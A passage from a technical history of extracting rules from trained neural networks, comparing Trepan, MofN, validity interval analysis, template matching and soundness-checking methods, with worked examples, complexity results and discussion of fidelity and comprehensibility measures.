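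The size of that saving is uncertain because the thesis prints two literal counts for what should be the same NETtalk rules. The table comparing MofN-sws with C4.5 gives 661.9, and the table on the effect of soft weight-sharing gives 616.1. The saving of 108 literals is based on the lower count. With the higher count, it would be only about 63 literals, or 9% instead of 15%.

Soft weight-sharing does not explain the accuracy of MofN's rules on these networks. MofN does its own clustering and averaging and then retrains the biases, which seems to have been enough on these two tasks. This result is hard to reconcile with Towell's 1991 report. The datasets and the training method were different, but Craven's experiments do not isolate which difference mattered. They do suggest that unclustered weights were a smaller obstacle than researchers had assumed, and that the length of the rules was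 a bigger one.

### Trepan: learning a tree from the network's answers

In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* proposed treating extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. A learning program normally has only the examples it is given. Here the program is learning the network's own behaviour, so it can make up any example and run it through the network to get the class.

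The 1994 method tested whether the network puts every example that satisfies a set of conditions in the same class. This is easy to check for a single unit but hard for a network with hidden units. Its successor, Trepan, needs only the network's class for one example at a time. In learning theory terms, the network is an oracle that answers membership queries. Trepan also outputs a decision tree instead of rules. A tree assigns a class to every possible example, so the program never has to work out which cases a set of rules has missed.

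Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, published the algorithm in 1996, and Craven's thesis gives a slightly revised version:

1. Replace the class of every training example with the network's answer, even where the network is wrong. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf whose expansion could add most to the tree's fidelity.
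3. Build an M-of-N test that separates the classes at that leaf as well as possible.
4. Split the leaf in two. Draw new examples until each new leaf has a minimum number (10,000 in most of the thesis), and label the leaf with the network's most common answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the leaves are pure enough or the tree reaches a size limit.
6. Of all the trees produced along the way, return the one that agrees with the network most often on examples set aside for this purpose.

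For step 2, Trepan scores each leaf $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

where $\text{reach}(n)$ is the share of examples that end up at the leaf and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is how often the tree matches the network there. A leaf that receives 40% of examples with 95% fidelity scores 0.02. One that receives only 10%, but with 70% fidelity, scores 0.03, so Trepan expands it first. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total rate of disagreement with the network.

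Trepan builds the M-of-N test in step 3 by starting with the best test on a single feature. It then repeatedly adds a condition, either keeping M the same or raising it by one. For example, "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". Trepan keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects changes that do not significantly alter how the test divides the examples.

A leaf counts as pure when enough examples reach it and all have the same class. To be confident that at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples at the leaf belong to that class, Trepan needs

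$$m = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

unanimous answers, where $z$ depends on the required level of confidence. For 95% confidence in 95% purity, $z$ is about 1.645 and 52 answers are enough.

#### Where the extra examples come from

In an ordinary tree learner, each test splits the training data further, so the tests near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. Trepan avoids this by generating more examples. It estimates from the training data how often each feature takes each value, picks a value for every feature in those proportions, and labels the resulting example with the network's output. An example generated for a particular leaf must also satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf.

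Trepan draws each feature's value separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality. To reduce this problem, it re-estimates the feature distributions at a leaf from the training examples that reach it, if those examples differ significantly from the ones higher in the tree.

M-of-N tests introduce a further distortion. To satisfy "1 of {a, b}", Trepan chooses one of the two conditions at random, makes it true, and draws the other feature as usual. If a and b are independent and each is true half the time, both are true in half of the drawn examples but in only a third of the real examples that pass the test.

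Craven tested how much the drawn examples contribute by running Trepan without them. Fidelity fell clearly on three of six tasks, including NETtalk and promoters, and hardly changed on two. It rose considerably on the remaining task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines. The features in that task depend strongly on one another, and Craven concluded that the drawn examples had been misleading. Drawing every value with equal probability gave much worse results still on that task, because Trepan was then working on cases that hardly ever arise.

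### Trepan and MofN on the same networks

Craven applied Trepan to the networks from the MofN-sws experiments, so the two methods can be compared directly. To measure length, he converted each tree into rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf. Every rule then repeats the test at the root, so he also counted feature references, including each condition in the tree only once.

| | NETtalk, MofN-sws | NETtalk, Trepan | Promoters, MofN-sws | Promoters, Trepan |
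|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 91.5% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 84.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Rules | 17.5 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Literals in the rules | 661.9 | 337.0 | 119.6 | 217.7 |
| Feature references | 661.9 | 71.7 | 119.6 | 119.7 |

On NETtalk, Trepan's tree is much shorter, whether measured as a tree or as rules, with no loss of fidelity. On promoters, the two methods' results are equally long when Trepan's is measured as a tree, but Trepan's is nearly twice as long when measured as rules. Trepan's fidelity on promoters was higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Neither method was significantly more accurate on either task.

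The promoter figures also show how well each description reproduces the network's mistakes. Because the task has only two classes, the number of errors of each kind follows from the accuracy and fidelity figures. For all 468 test examples, of which the network misclassified about 37, the approximate numbers are:

| | MofN-sws | Trepan |
|---|---|---|
| Network errors that the description repeats | 19 | 25 |
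| Network errors that it corrects | 18 | 12 |
| New errors that it adds | 33 | 26 |

Trepan repeats about two-thirds of the network's errors, and MofN-sws repeats about half. This fits how they work, since Trepan learns from the network's answers, right or wrong, while MofN retrains the biases on the correct answers. Still, about half of the errors in Trepan's tree are not the network's, so someone using the tree to find faults in the network would have to check each one.

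#### What M-of-N tests add

Trepan kept M-of-N tests even though it did not use the network's weights. Craven compared it on six tasks with a version that tests one feature at a time, letting both trees grow to 31 tests. On most tasks, M-of-N tests gave higher fidelity for the same number of tests. The advantage was largest on promoters, where a tree with a single M-of-N test matched the network more closely than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

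A tree that tests one feature at a time needs $\binom{N+1}{M}-1$ tests to express an M-of-N condition on N separate features. A "4 of 10" condition takes 329 tests, more than ten times the limit, which makes the promoter result less surprising.

The comparison somewhat favors M-of-N tests, as Craven pointed out, because one such test may contain many conditions. In his main experiments, the promoter trees had about 12 tests but 106 feature references, whereas C4.5's trees had seven tests and seven feature references. The M-of-N trees described the network better, but they were not small.

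### From reading weights to asking for answers

Trepan could also describe systems to which MofN did not apply. Craven ran it on six classification tasks and compared its trees with those from C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, two algorithms that learn only from the training examples. ID2-of-3+ is Craven's improved version of Murphy and Pazzani's program for learning trees with M-of-N tests.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
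|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% |

The model for telephone faults was a group of twenty networks that voted on each answer and had about 10,800 weights and biases in total. Rules for every unit in all twenty would have been unreadable, but Trepan's trees averaged fewer than ten tests.

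Trepan was more accurate than both rivals on five tasks, and significantly so on three. Craven had chosen the tasks because networks did well on them, so the table does not show how often extraction is worthwhile. On NETtalk, however, ID2-of-3+ learned a significantly more accurate tree than Trepan without using a network. Its tree was about five times as large, and Craven attributed most of the difference to the size limit on Trepan.

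Researchers had trained two other networks without rule extraction in mind. One, by Crites and Barto, controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by deciding whether each should stop or continue. A Trepan tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of situations. Most disagreements arose where the network rated the two actions about equally, so they probably mattered little.

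Craven and Shavlik argued for querying because of this generality. Unit-by-unit extraction works poorly when hidden units rely on activations between on and off, as many do. One concept may also be spread across many units, so that correct rules for each unit would not reveal it. The rules also get longer as the network gets larger, even if it computes nothing more complicated. A tree built from the network's outputs depends only on what the network computes, and the user can stop growing it at any size.

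Craven also objected to training networks in a special way to make them readable, as his own MofN-sws does. Such training produces a different network, which may generalise differently. If the standard network was better for the task, it remains unexplained.

Despite these arguments, rule extraction did not quickly gain a wide following. Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that after nearly a decade of active research, it had not had the impact it should have.

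### What is lost without the weights

A tree built from a network's answers describes which class the network will give, but not how the network computes it. The first test in one of Craven's promoter trees is whether at least four of ten conditions hold. Some of the conditions concern nucleotides near the minus35 region and others nucleotides near minus10, so four matches in either region alone would pass. MofN's rules for Towell and Shavlik's knowledge-based network kept the two regions separate and required both. The two networks were different, so they may not have learned the same thing. But even if Craven's network had a hidden unit for each region, Trepan could not have detected this from the network's answers.

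Craven accepted that reading the weights could give better results for knowledge-based networks, since many of their units may still correspond to meaningful rules, and he suggested combining this with querying. Trepan can also use a single hidden unit as the oracle and describe when it is on, but someone still has to decide which units are worth describing.

Querying also gives up certainty about rare cases. A rule that follows from a unit's weights alone is guaranteed to hold even for inputs that nobody has tried, but Trepan relies on the network's answers to a limited set of examples. If the network makes an exception for one in every 20,000 examples that reach a leaf, there is a 61% chance that 10,000 drawn examples will not include it, and the tree will then leave it out. MofN had already given up part of this guarantee by using training examples to decide which clusters to delete.

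## Faults and repairs, 1994 to 2001

While Craven and Shavlik turned from analyzing weights to querying the network, other researchers kept extracting rules from the weights and tried to repair particular weaknesses of SUBSET and MofN. Most of the repairs worked, but each lost some advantage of the original methods, such as short rules, accuracy or the ability to start from any trained network.

### Units that are neither on nor off

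Towell and Shavlik assumed that every hidden unit in a trained network is either on or off. Thrun objected in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that many networks do not meet this requirement. In a distributed representation, several hidden units together represent one concept, so a rule for any one of them may mean little to a person.

Thrun argued that expecting people who want rules to design their networks to suit rule extraction would rule out most existing networks. It would also discourage distributed representations, which researchers often credited for networks' ability to generalise.

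Thrun's alternative, validity interval analysis, tests a rule against the whole network. The rules have the form "if every input lies within its stated range, the class is C". To test one, the program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. Give each input the range stated in the rule, and each hidden unit the full range from 0 to 1. Give the output unit the range it would have if the class were not C.
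2. Take one layer of links at a time. Convert the ranges of the receiving units into ranges for their weighted inputs. This leaves only linear constraints on the activations of the sending units.
3. Narrow the range of each receiving unit, and then of each sending unit, by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that linear constraints allow.
4. Repeat for all layers until some range becomes empty or nothing changes.

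An empty range proves the rule, because no input can satisfy its conditions and get a different class. If the ranges stop changing and none is empty, the rule is unproved and may be right or wrong.

Gallant's test can fail to confirm that a unit is always off, because it can combine hidden activations that never occur together. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and hidden units P and Q each have a weight of 4 from $x$ and a bias of 2. Their activations are always equal and lie between 0.12 and 0.88. The output unit has weights of 1 from P and −1 from Q, and a bias of 0.5. Its weighted input is always 0, which is below the bias, so it is always off. But the test combines the highest value of P with the lowest value of Q and gets 0.76, which exceeds the bias.

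Validity interval analysis succeeds in proving that the output unit cannot be on. If it were on, P would have to exceed Q by more than 0.5, so P would be above 0.62 and Q below 0.38. P is above 0.62 only when $x$ is above 0.62, and Q is below 0.38 only when $x$ is below 0.38. No value of $x$ meets both conditions.

#### Correct rules that the test misses

The method can fail when three or more hidden units depend on one another. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden units, P, Q and R, each with a bias of 0.5. P has a weight of 1 from $x_1$, Q has a weight of 1 from $x_2$, and R has a weight of 0.5 from each input. The output unit has weights of 1, 1 and −2 from P, Q and R, and a bias of 0.2. The activation curve is almost straight in this range, so P + Q is almost equal to 2R. The output unit's weighted input therefore stays within 0.003 of zero, below its bias,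 so the unit is always off.

The program looks for a contradiction by assuming that P + Q − 2R exceeds 0.2. Each hidden activation can lie between 0.38 and 0.62. Linear programming lowers the upper limit for R to 0.52, but it cannot narrow the ranges for P and Q. In the layer below, the new limit requires $x_1 + x_2$ to be less than 1.18. Each input can still take any value from 0 to 1 if the other is small enough, so no range changes and the program stops without a proof. The separate ranges do not record that R can be low only when P and Q are low on average.

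Thrun acknowledged that analysing each layer separately makes the method too conservative and can make it miss correct rules. Optimising over several layers at once would find more general rules. But that problem is no longer linear, and Thrun warned that efficient methods for solving it might accept rules that do not describe the network accurately.

#### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. He wanted to describe which joint angles were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. The program picked a random configuration that no rule yet covered, started with a rule for that configuration alone, and widened the ranges as long as it could still prove the rule.

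| Rules extracted | Average coverage of one rule | Coverage of all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

The first ten rules overlap heavily, since ten non-overlapping rules of that size would cover about 98% of the configurations. Thrun's text also gives 11 as the average number of rules needed to cover half of the configurations, which does not fit the table.

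Some rules were very general. One, which covers 17.1% of all configurations, classifies the arm as safe whenever its second joint is at no more than 90.5° and its third at no more than 27.3°, regardless of the other joints. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, however, the rules became very specific. The boundary is curved and each rule covers a box, so no finite number of rules can cover everything.

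The method's rules are therefore certain to be right, but there may be far too many to read. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". But the number of rules depends heavily on the task. Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003) extracted similar box-shaped rules by running interval arithmetic backwards from the outputs. On their four databases, the best single rule covered 86% of the network's output, and in other cases 64 rules covered all of it.

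### Finding the closest M-of-N rule

MofN's clustering is greedy, so it never reconsiders a merger. Its stopping distance ignores the unit's bias, and it can leave a rule in weighted form. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, illustrate this last problem with a MofN rule for minus35 that has seven weighted terms. They also criticise MofN for needing a lot of computation and a fixed set of training examples.

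Their method extends the templates of RuleNet, which covered at most two conditions and no negations. For each unit, it finds the M-of-N rule whose ideal weights are closest to the actual ones. Inputs are coded as −1 for false and 1 for true. In the template for an M-of-N rule, the N relevant links have weights of size $p$, negative for negated antecedents, and all other weights are zero. If $t$ antecedents are true, they contribute $tp$ and the false ones subtract $(N-t)p$, so the weighted input is $(2t-N)p$. The template's bias is

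$$(2M-N-1)\,p$$

which lies halfway between the weighted inputs for $M-1$ and $M$ true antecedents.

A unit with $n$ inputs has $2n \cdot 3^{n-1}$ possible M-of-N rules, counting each way of writing a rule separately. That is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. With this coding, the bias depends only on M and N, so for a given M and N the closest template uses the N links with the largest absolute weights. Alexander also proved that the program can skip every template whose bias has the opposite sign to the unit's. For an even number of inputs, this leaves $n^2/4 + n/2$ candidates, or 30 for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

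For each candidate, the best value of $p$ has a simple formula. If $\theta$ is the unit's bias and $c = 2M-N-1$, then

$$p^* = \frac{\sum |w_i| + c\,\theta}{N + c^2}$$

where the sum covers the N chosen links. The program then selects the template with the smallest squared distance from the unit's weights and bias.

#### Two small units

MofN leaves the unit with five links of weight 2.0, five of weight 2.3 and a bias of 9.9 as a weighted sum, although it computes a plain 5-of-10 rule. Changing the inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 halves the weights to 1.0 and 1.15 and moves the bias to −0.85. These are the five closest of the 30 candidates, with the squared distance also given as a share of the total squared size of the weights and bias:

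| Template | Best $p$ | Squared distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.8% |
| 5 of 9 | 1.08 | 1.77 | 14% |
| 4 of 8 | 1.07 | 2.10 | 17% |
| 4 of 9 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 18% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.70 | 3.03 | 25% |

The correct rule wins by a wide margin, and the program needs neither training examples nor a stopping distance for clusters.

However, a template whose weights are close to a unit's may still behave differently. For example, the unit with weights of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and a bias of 4.15 requires R and at least one of P and Q. MofN's rule for it makes one error. In the new coding, the weights are 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 and the bias is 1.0. The closest plain template is "P and Q and R", at a distance of 0.52, compared with 1.01 for "2 of {P, Q, R}". But "P and Q and R" misses two of the three patterns that switch the unit on, so it makes more errors than MofN's rule.

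The share is 12% here, which is some warning. Alexander and Mozer call this share the extraction error and suggest it as a rough check on whether the rule is valid. They also recommend checking $p^*$, since a small value means the unit's activations may not be close to either end of the curve. MofN has no comparable warning.

They added a wider class of rules that combine an M-of-N condition with other necessary or sufficient conditions. Two examples are "R and 1 of {P, Q}" and "$x_1$ and 2 of {$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$}". The second replaces the three rules that SUBSET needs to describe the five-input unit. The wider search needs 150 templates for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty.

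#### Accuracy of the closest rules

Alexander and Mozer averaged their results over ten sets of starting weights. They used no domain theory.

| Task | Network accuracy on test examples | Rule accuracy on test examples |
|---|---|---|
| First MONK's problem | 100% | 100% |
| Second MONK's problem | 100% | 100% |
| Third MONK's problem (errors added to training data) | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Party of US representatives | 95.7% | 95.9% |
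| Breast cancer | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |

For the second MONK's problem, the extracted rules were the correct solution, with one hidden unit representing "at least two" and another "at least three". For the task of classifying representatives, the most common result was a single rule using seven votes. The breast cancer task required two extra steps, keeping the weights into hidden units positive and briefly retraining the output units after extracting the hidden units' rules.

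Promoters were the exception, with the rules almost seven percentage points less accurate than the network. Alexander and Mozer cite 93% to 96% accuracy for Towell and Shavlik's rules, but those rules had the benefit of a domain theory, so the comparison does not test the extraction methods alone. The templates did give a much simpler description, a single rule that requires any 5 of 13 listed nucleotides without separating the two binding regions. Alexander and Mozer expected MofN to be more accurate in general and presented their method as a way to get the nearest readable rule with less computation.

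### Training every weight to the same size

Template matching chooses the best rule for the weights training produced. If those weights vary widely, even the best rule may be poor. *Extracting M-of-N rules from trained neural networks* (Setiono, 2000) instead changes how the network uses its weights, which makes them similar without a domain theory.

Every input is −1 or 1. The network multiplies each input by $\tanh(w)$, the hyperbolic tangent of its weight $w$, instead of by $w$ itself. This S-shaped function turns a weight of 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96, and 3 into 0.995. The effective weights stay between −1 and 1 however large the original weights grow, so large weights that differ a good deal become almost equal in size.

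Extraction then only requires counting. Suppose a hidden unit has five links with effective weights of 1 or −1, and no bias. Each weight's sign shows whether its antecedent is plain or negated. If $t$ of the five antecedents are true, the weighted input is $2t-5$, so it can only be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. The unit's activation is the hyperbolic tangent of this input. If the output depends on whether the activation is above 0.9, the weighted input has to be above 1.47, which takes at least four true antecedents, so the rule is "4 of 5".

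This also relaxes the on-or-off assumption. The hidden unit in the example has six possible activations, and a cut-off between any two of them corresponds to an exact value of M. The rules become more complicated if the output depends on several hidden units whose intermediate activations all matter.

The effective weights do not have to be exactly 1. *Learning M-of-N Concepts for Medical Diagnosis Using Neural Networks* (Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida, 2000) describes them as "near one". If they are all between 0.95 and 1 in size, then for a unit with up to 38 links, one more true antecedent always gives a higher weighted input, whichever antecedents are true, so the count alone determines the order of the activations. The hyperbolic tangent leaves small weights almost unchanged (a weight of 0.1 is still about 0.1), so a link that the network does not need has to be pruned or driven to zero.

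Setiono called extraction from such a network trivial and reported simple, accurate rules for several widely used datasets, including some with thousands of examples and many features. Hayashi and colleagues applied the method to disorders of the liver and bile ducts and also described the rules as concise and accurate. They argued that M-of-N rules suit medicine because a doctor may diagnose an illness when a patient has, for example, at least two of four symptoms.

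Setiono's method makes the network less flexible. One hidden unit can no longer give two antecedents different importance, so a rule with weights of 5.1 and 3.5 has to be spread over several units. Inputs with more than two values need recoding, which adds features. The method also cannot explain a network that someone else has already trained, which was Craven's objection to special training. However, it avoids averaging weights after training, when the network can no longer adapt to the change. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) notes more generally that networks are easier to turn into rules when constraints during training leave fewer dependencies in them.

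### Soundness and completeness

None of these changes to M-of-N extraction guarantees that the rules agree with the network. In logicians' terms, a set of rules for a conclusion is sound if the network reaches that conclusion whenever a rule fires, and complete if some rule fires whenever the network reaches the conclusion. Errors of commission make rules unsound, and errors of omission make them incomplete.

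For one M-of-N rule and one unit, both properties are easy to check. Suppose the unit has no links apart from the N in the rule. The rule is sound if the M smallest weights together exceed the bias, and complete if the $M-1$ largest do not. (If there are other links, the first check sets them to their least favourable values and the second to their most favourable.) For the unit with inputs P, Q and R:

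| Rule | Soundness check | Completeness check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of {P, Q, R} | 2.0 + 2.1 = 4.1, below 4.15 | 2.2, below 4.15 | complete but not sound |
| P and Q and R | 2.0 + 2.1 + 2.2 = 6.3, above 4.15 | 2.1 + 2.2 = 4.3, above 4.15 | sound but not complete |

MofN's six steps do not include a check of the extracted rules against the original unit, although one would take little time. The check could show where the rules differ from the unit, but not how those differences combine across a whole network.

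Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, aimed to prove soundness for whole networks. Their method extracts nonmonotonic rules, in which a new fact can cancel a conclusion. For example, the rule "A if B and not C" no longer supports A if C turns out to be true. The method uses a partial ordering of input patterns to infer the network's output for many patterns from its output for one.

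#### Ordering the input patterns

Such an ordering saves work for the five-input unit that computes "$x_1$ and 2 of {$x_2$, $x_3$, not $x_5$}". With $x_4$ left out and "not $x_5$" treated as an input, the unit's weights are 6, 4, 4 and 4 and its bias is 13. Pattern $a$ comes before pattern $b$ if every literal that is true in $a$ is also true in $b$. Moving up the order can only raise the weighted input, so if $a$ switches the unit on, $b$ does too, and if $b$ leaves it off, so does $a$.

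There are 16 patterns. The program might first try the pattern with everything true except $x_1$. The weighted input is 12, so the unit is off, and it must also be off for the seven patterns below it. The program could then try the three patterns with $x_1$ and one other literal true. Each gives 10, so the unit is off, and it must also be off for $x_1$ alone. The three patterns with $x_1$ and two others true each give 14 and switch the unit on, so the pattern with all four true does too. These seven tests settle all 16 patterns. The lowest patterns that switch the unit on are the three conjunctive rules that SUBSET finds.

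A second ordering saves more tests by also placing one pattern above another if it replaces a literal with one of equal or larger weight. Since $x_2$, $x_3$ and "not $x_5$" have equal weights, testing one of the three patterns in each group also gives the result for the other two. Three tests are therefore enough, and the lowest pattern that switches the unit on represents the whole M-of-N rule.

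For a 10-of-20 unit, a program that uses only the first ordering has to test every pattern with exactly ten inputs on and every pattern with exactly nine on, 352,716 in all. If it can also use the fact that the weights are equal, it needs only two tests, one of each kind. A search whose ordering ignores the sizes of the weights therefore has the same guarantees as an exhaustive search but can still take exponentially long.

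#### What the guarantee covers

Garcez and colleagues proved that their extraction algorithm is sound and complete for what they call regular networks. It queries these networks as a whole, using pruning rules based on the ordering of input patterns to reduce the number it has to consider. Simplification rules then shorten the extracted rule set.

Networks in general are not regular. In a network for "exactly one of two", switching on more inputs can turn the output either on or off. Garcez and colleagues showed that non-regular networks always contain regular subnetworks. Their program extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them in a way that preserves soundness. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998), an earlier version of this work, states that this step has to give up completeness. Every extracted rule therefore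 holds, but the network may still give answers that no rule predicts.

Soundness alone is a weak guarantee, since an empty set of rules is sound. The method's usefulness depends on how much of the network's behaviour the rules cover in practice. Garcez and colleagues reported very high fidelity on standard examples and real problems.

### Why the difficulty remains

El Mekkaoui and colleagues name search complexity as the major problem with methods that propose rules and test them. Better search can reduce the computation needed for many networks, but complexity theory sets limits on any algorithm's worst-case performance. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) examined these limits for both ways of extracting rules.

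Part of the difficulty arises even in a single unit, when deciding whether two links with similar weights are interchangeable. Suppose all the weights and the bias $\theta$ are whole numbers, and two links have weights $w$ and $w+1$. Swapping a signal from one to the other changes the unit's output only if the weights of the remaining active links add up to exactly $\theta - w$. Deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. However, the hard cases need weights with many digits. For small whole numbers, a program can keep a list of the possible totals.

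Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that even checking whether an M-of-N rule holds for a whole network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample shows that a rule is wrong, but no fast method can confirm every correct rule unless P = NP. The result covers networks of step units with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted input minus the bias when that is positive and zero otherwise.

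The proof for ReLU networks turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Wurm builds a network with a unit for each clause, whose activation is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds up their activations and subtracts $q-1$, where $q$ is the number of clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check such rules would therefore also be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this kind.

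For step units, Wurm's proof puts the puzzle in the rule's conditions, which can be arbitrarily complicated formulas. The proof therefore has little bearing on the M-of-N rules of Towell and Shavlik, whose antecedents are plain literals. But a network of step units can also compute the puzzle's formula, and then even the simple rule "the output is always off" is just as hard to check. So the problem remains hard even when every unit is fully on or off, as SUBSET and MofN have to assume.

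Wurm also proved a theorem about completeness, which states that a finite set of M-of-N or other if-then rules can determine the output of a ReLU network with real-valued inputs and outputs everywhere only if that output is constant. Otherwise, the function could change slightly in some region without breaking any rule. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with true-or-false inputs, because a finite list of rules can cover all $2^n$ patterns of its $n$ inputs.

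Wurm writes that he or she knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, which overlooks Thrun's validity intervals. Thrun's method also shows one way to work despite the obstacle that Wurm's proof describes. Each step uses linear programming, for which fast algorithms exist, but the method leaves some correct rules unproved. An equally fast test that never missed a correct rule would have to get around the obstacle.

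## Measuring fidelity and comprehensibility, 1995 to 2026

No fast method can confirm every correct rule for a whole network, so researchers usually judge extracted rules by running them on examples and counting their parts. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) set out criteria for doing this. Its framework was still the prevailing one nine years later, according to *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?* (Zhou, 2004).

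### The 1995 criteria

*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* summarises the 1995 survey as comparing extraction methods on five points: the form of the rules, how far the method examines the inside of the network, whether it needs a special network or special training, the quality of the rules, and how long the method takes. Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility (the number of rules and of antecedents per rule) and consistency. Rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rule sets that classify the test examples in the same way.

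SUBSET and MofN differ in running time, in what they require of the network, and in the form and quality of their rules. Duch writes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that SUBSET's problem is the exponential growth in the number of possible rules, and that M-of-N rules are sometimes more compact and comprehensible than conjunctive ones.

Consistency can conflict with fidelity. Suppose two training sessions produce networks that are each 95% accurate on the same test set but err on different examples. In a two-class task, the networts then disagree on 10% of the set, and rules that copied each network perfectly would disagree just as often. Rules that corrected every error would be perfectly consistent but only 95% faithful. Consistency also measures only whether answers match, so two rule sets can be consistent even if they use different features.

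### Counting rules, literals and features

The two counts in the 1995 definition of comprehensibility can rank the same rule sets in opposite orders. The table compares five descriptions of a unit from an earlier example, with fidelity measured over all 128 input patterns. The unit is on when 5.1 × (number true of {B, C, D, E}) + 3.5 × (number true of {X, Y, Z}) exceeds 10.

| Description | Rules | Literals | Literals per rule | Features named | Fidelity |
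|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted rule | 1 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 100% |
| Three M-of-N rules | 3 | 14 | 4.7 | 7 | 100% |
| Conjunctive rules | 19 | 51 | 2.7 | 7 | 100% |
| "3 of {B, C, D, E, X, Y, Z}" | 1 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 95% |
| "2 of {B, C, D, E}" | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 87% |

Among the exact descriptions, the weighted rule has the fewest rules and literals, and the conjunctive list has the fewest literals per rule. The number of features doesn't distinguish them, because the unit depends on all seven features and every exact description must include them. None of these counts reflects the arithmetic that the weighted rule requires.

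The rule "2 of {B, C, D, E}" has the fewest literals and features but is the least faithful, so a rule's size tells readers little unless its fidelity is also reported. Many readers would probably prefer the "3 of 7" rule, which needs no weights and is wrong on only 6 of the 128 patterns.

The size of a description also differs from the work needed to apply it to one case. Suppose a decision tree tests B, C, D and E in turn and then X, Y and Z, stopping as soon as the answer is certain. The tree contains 33 tests, but a reader looks up only about four features per case if each feature is independently true half the time. With the conjunctive list, a reader must reject all 19 rules to establish that the unit is off.

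The choice of measure affected published comparisons too, including the one that Craven made between Trepan and MofN-sws on promoters.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, combined two counts into one score for decision trees:

$$U(n,b) = \alpha\,\frac{n}{5} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{b}{25}$$

Here $n$ is the number of leaves, $b$ is the number of branches on the paths from the root to the leaves, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of $n$ and $b$. Confalonieri and colleagues noted that the number of symbols inside each test also matters, especially for M-of-N tests, but left it out for simplicity. A tree with a single test therefore gets the same score whether that test contains one condition or thirteen.

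### Fidelity on which examples?

Fidelity figures depend just as much on the choice of examples. The unit described earlier has three large weights, from A, C and F, and five small ones. MofN may delete the small weights and write "2 of {A, C, F}", a rule that differs from the unit on 3 of the 256 input patterns.

MofN deletes the small weights only if none of those three patterns occurs in the training examples, so the rule's fidelity on the training examples is 100%. Its fidelity over all 256 patterns, counted equally, is 98.8%. If one hospital trains the network on its own patients and a second hospital uses it on patients of whom 10% show one of the three patterns, the rule's fidelity at the second hospital is 90%.

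Fidelity measured on training examples tends to be too high because the extraction method has already used them to decide what to keep. Measuring it over all possible inputs avoids this problem but can also be misleading. In the promoter network, a sequence switches on exactly one of the four input units for each of its 57 positions, so only about one in $2 \times 10^{34}$ of the possible input patterns represents a sequence. Fidelity over all the patterns would depend almost entirely on inputs that cannot occur.

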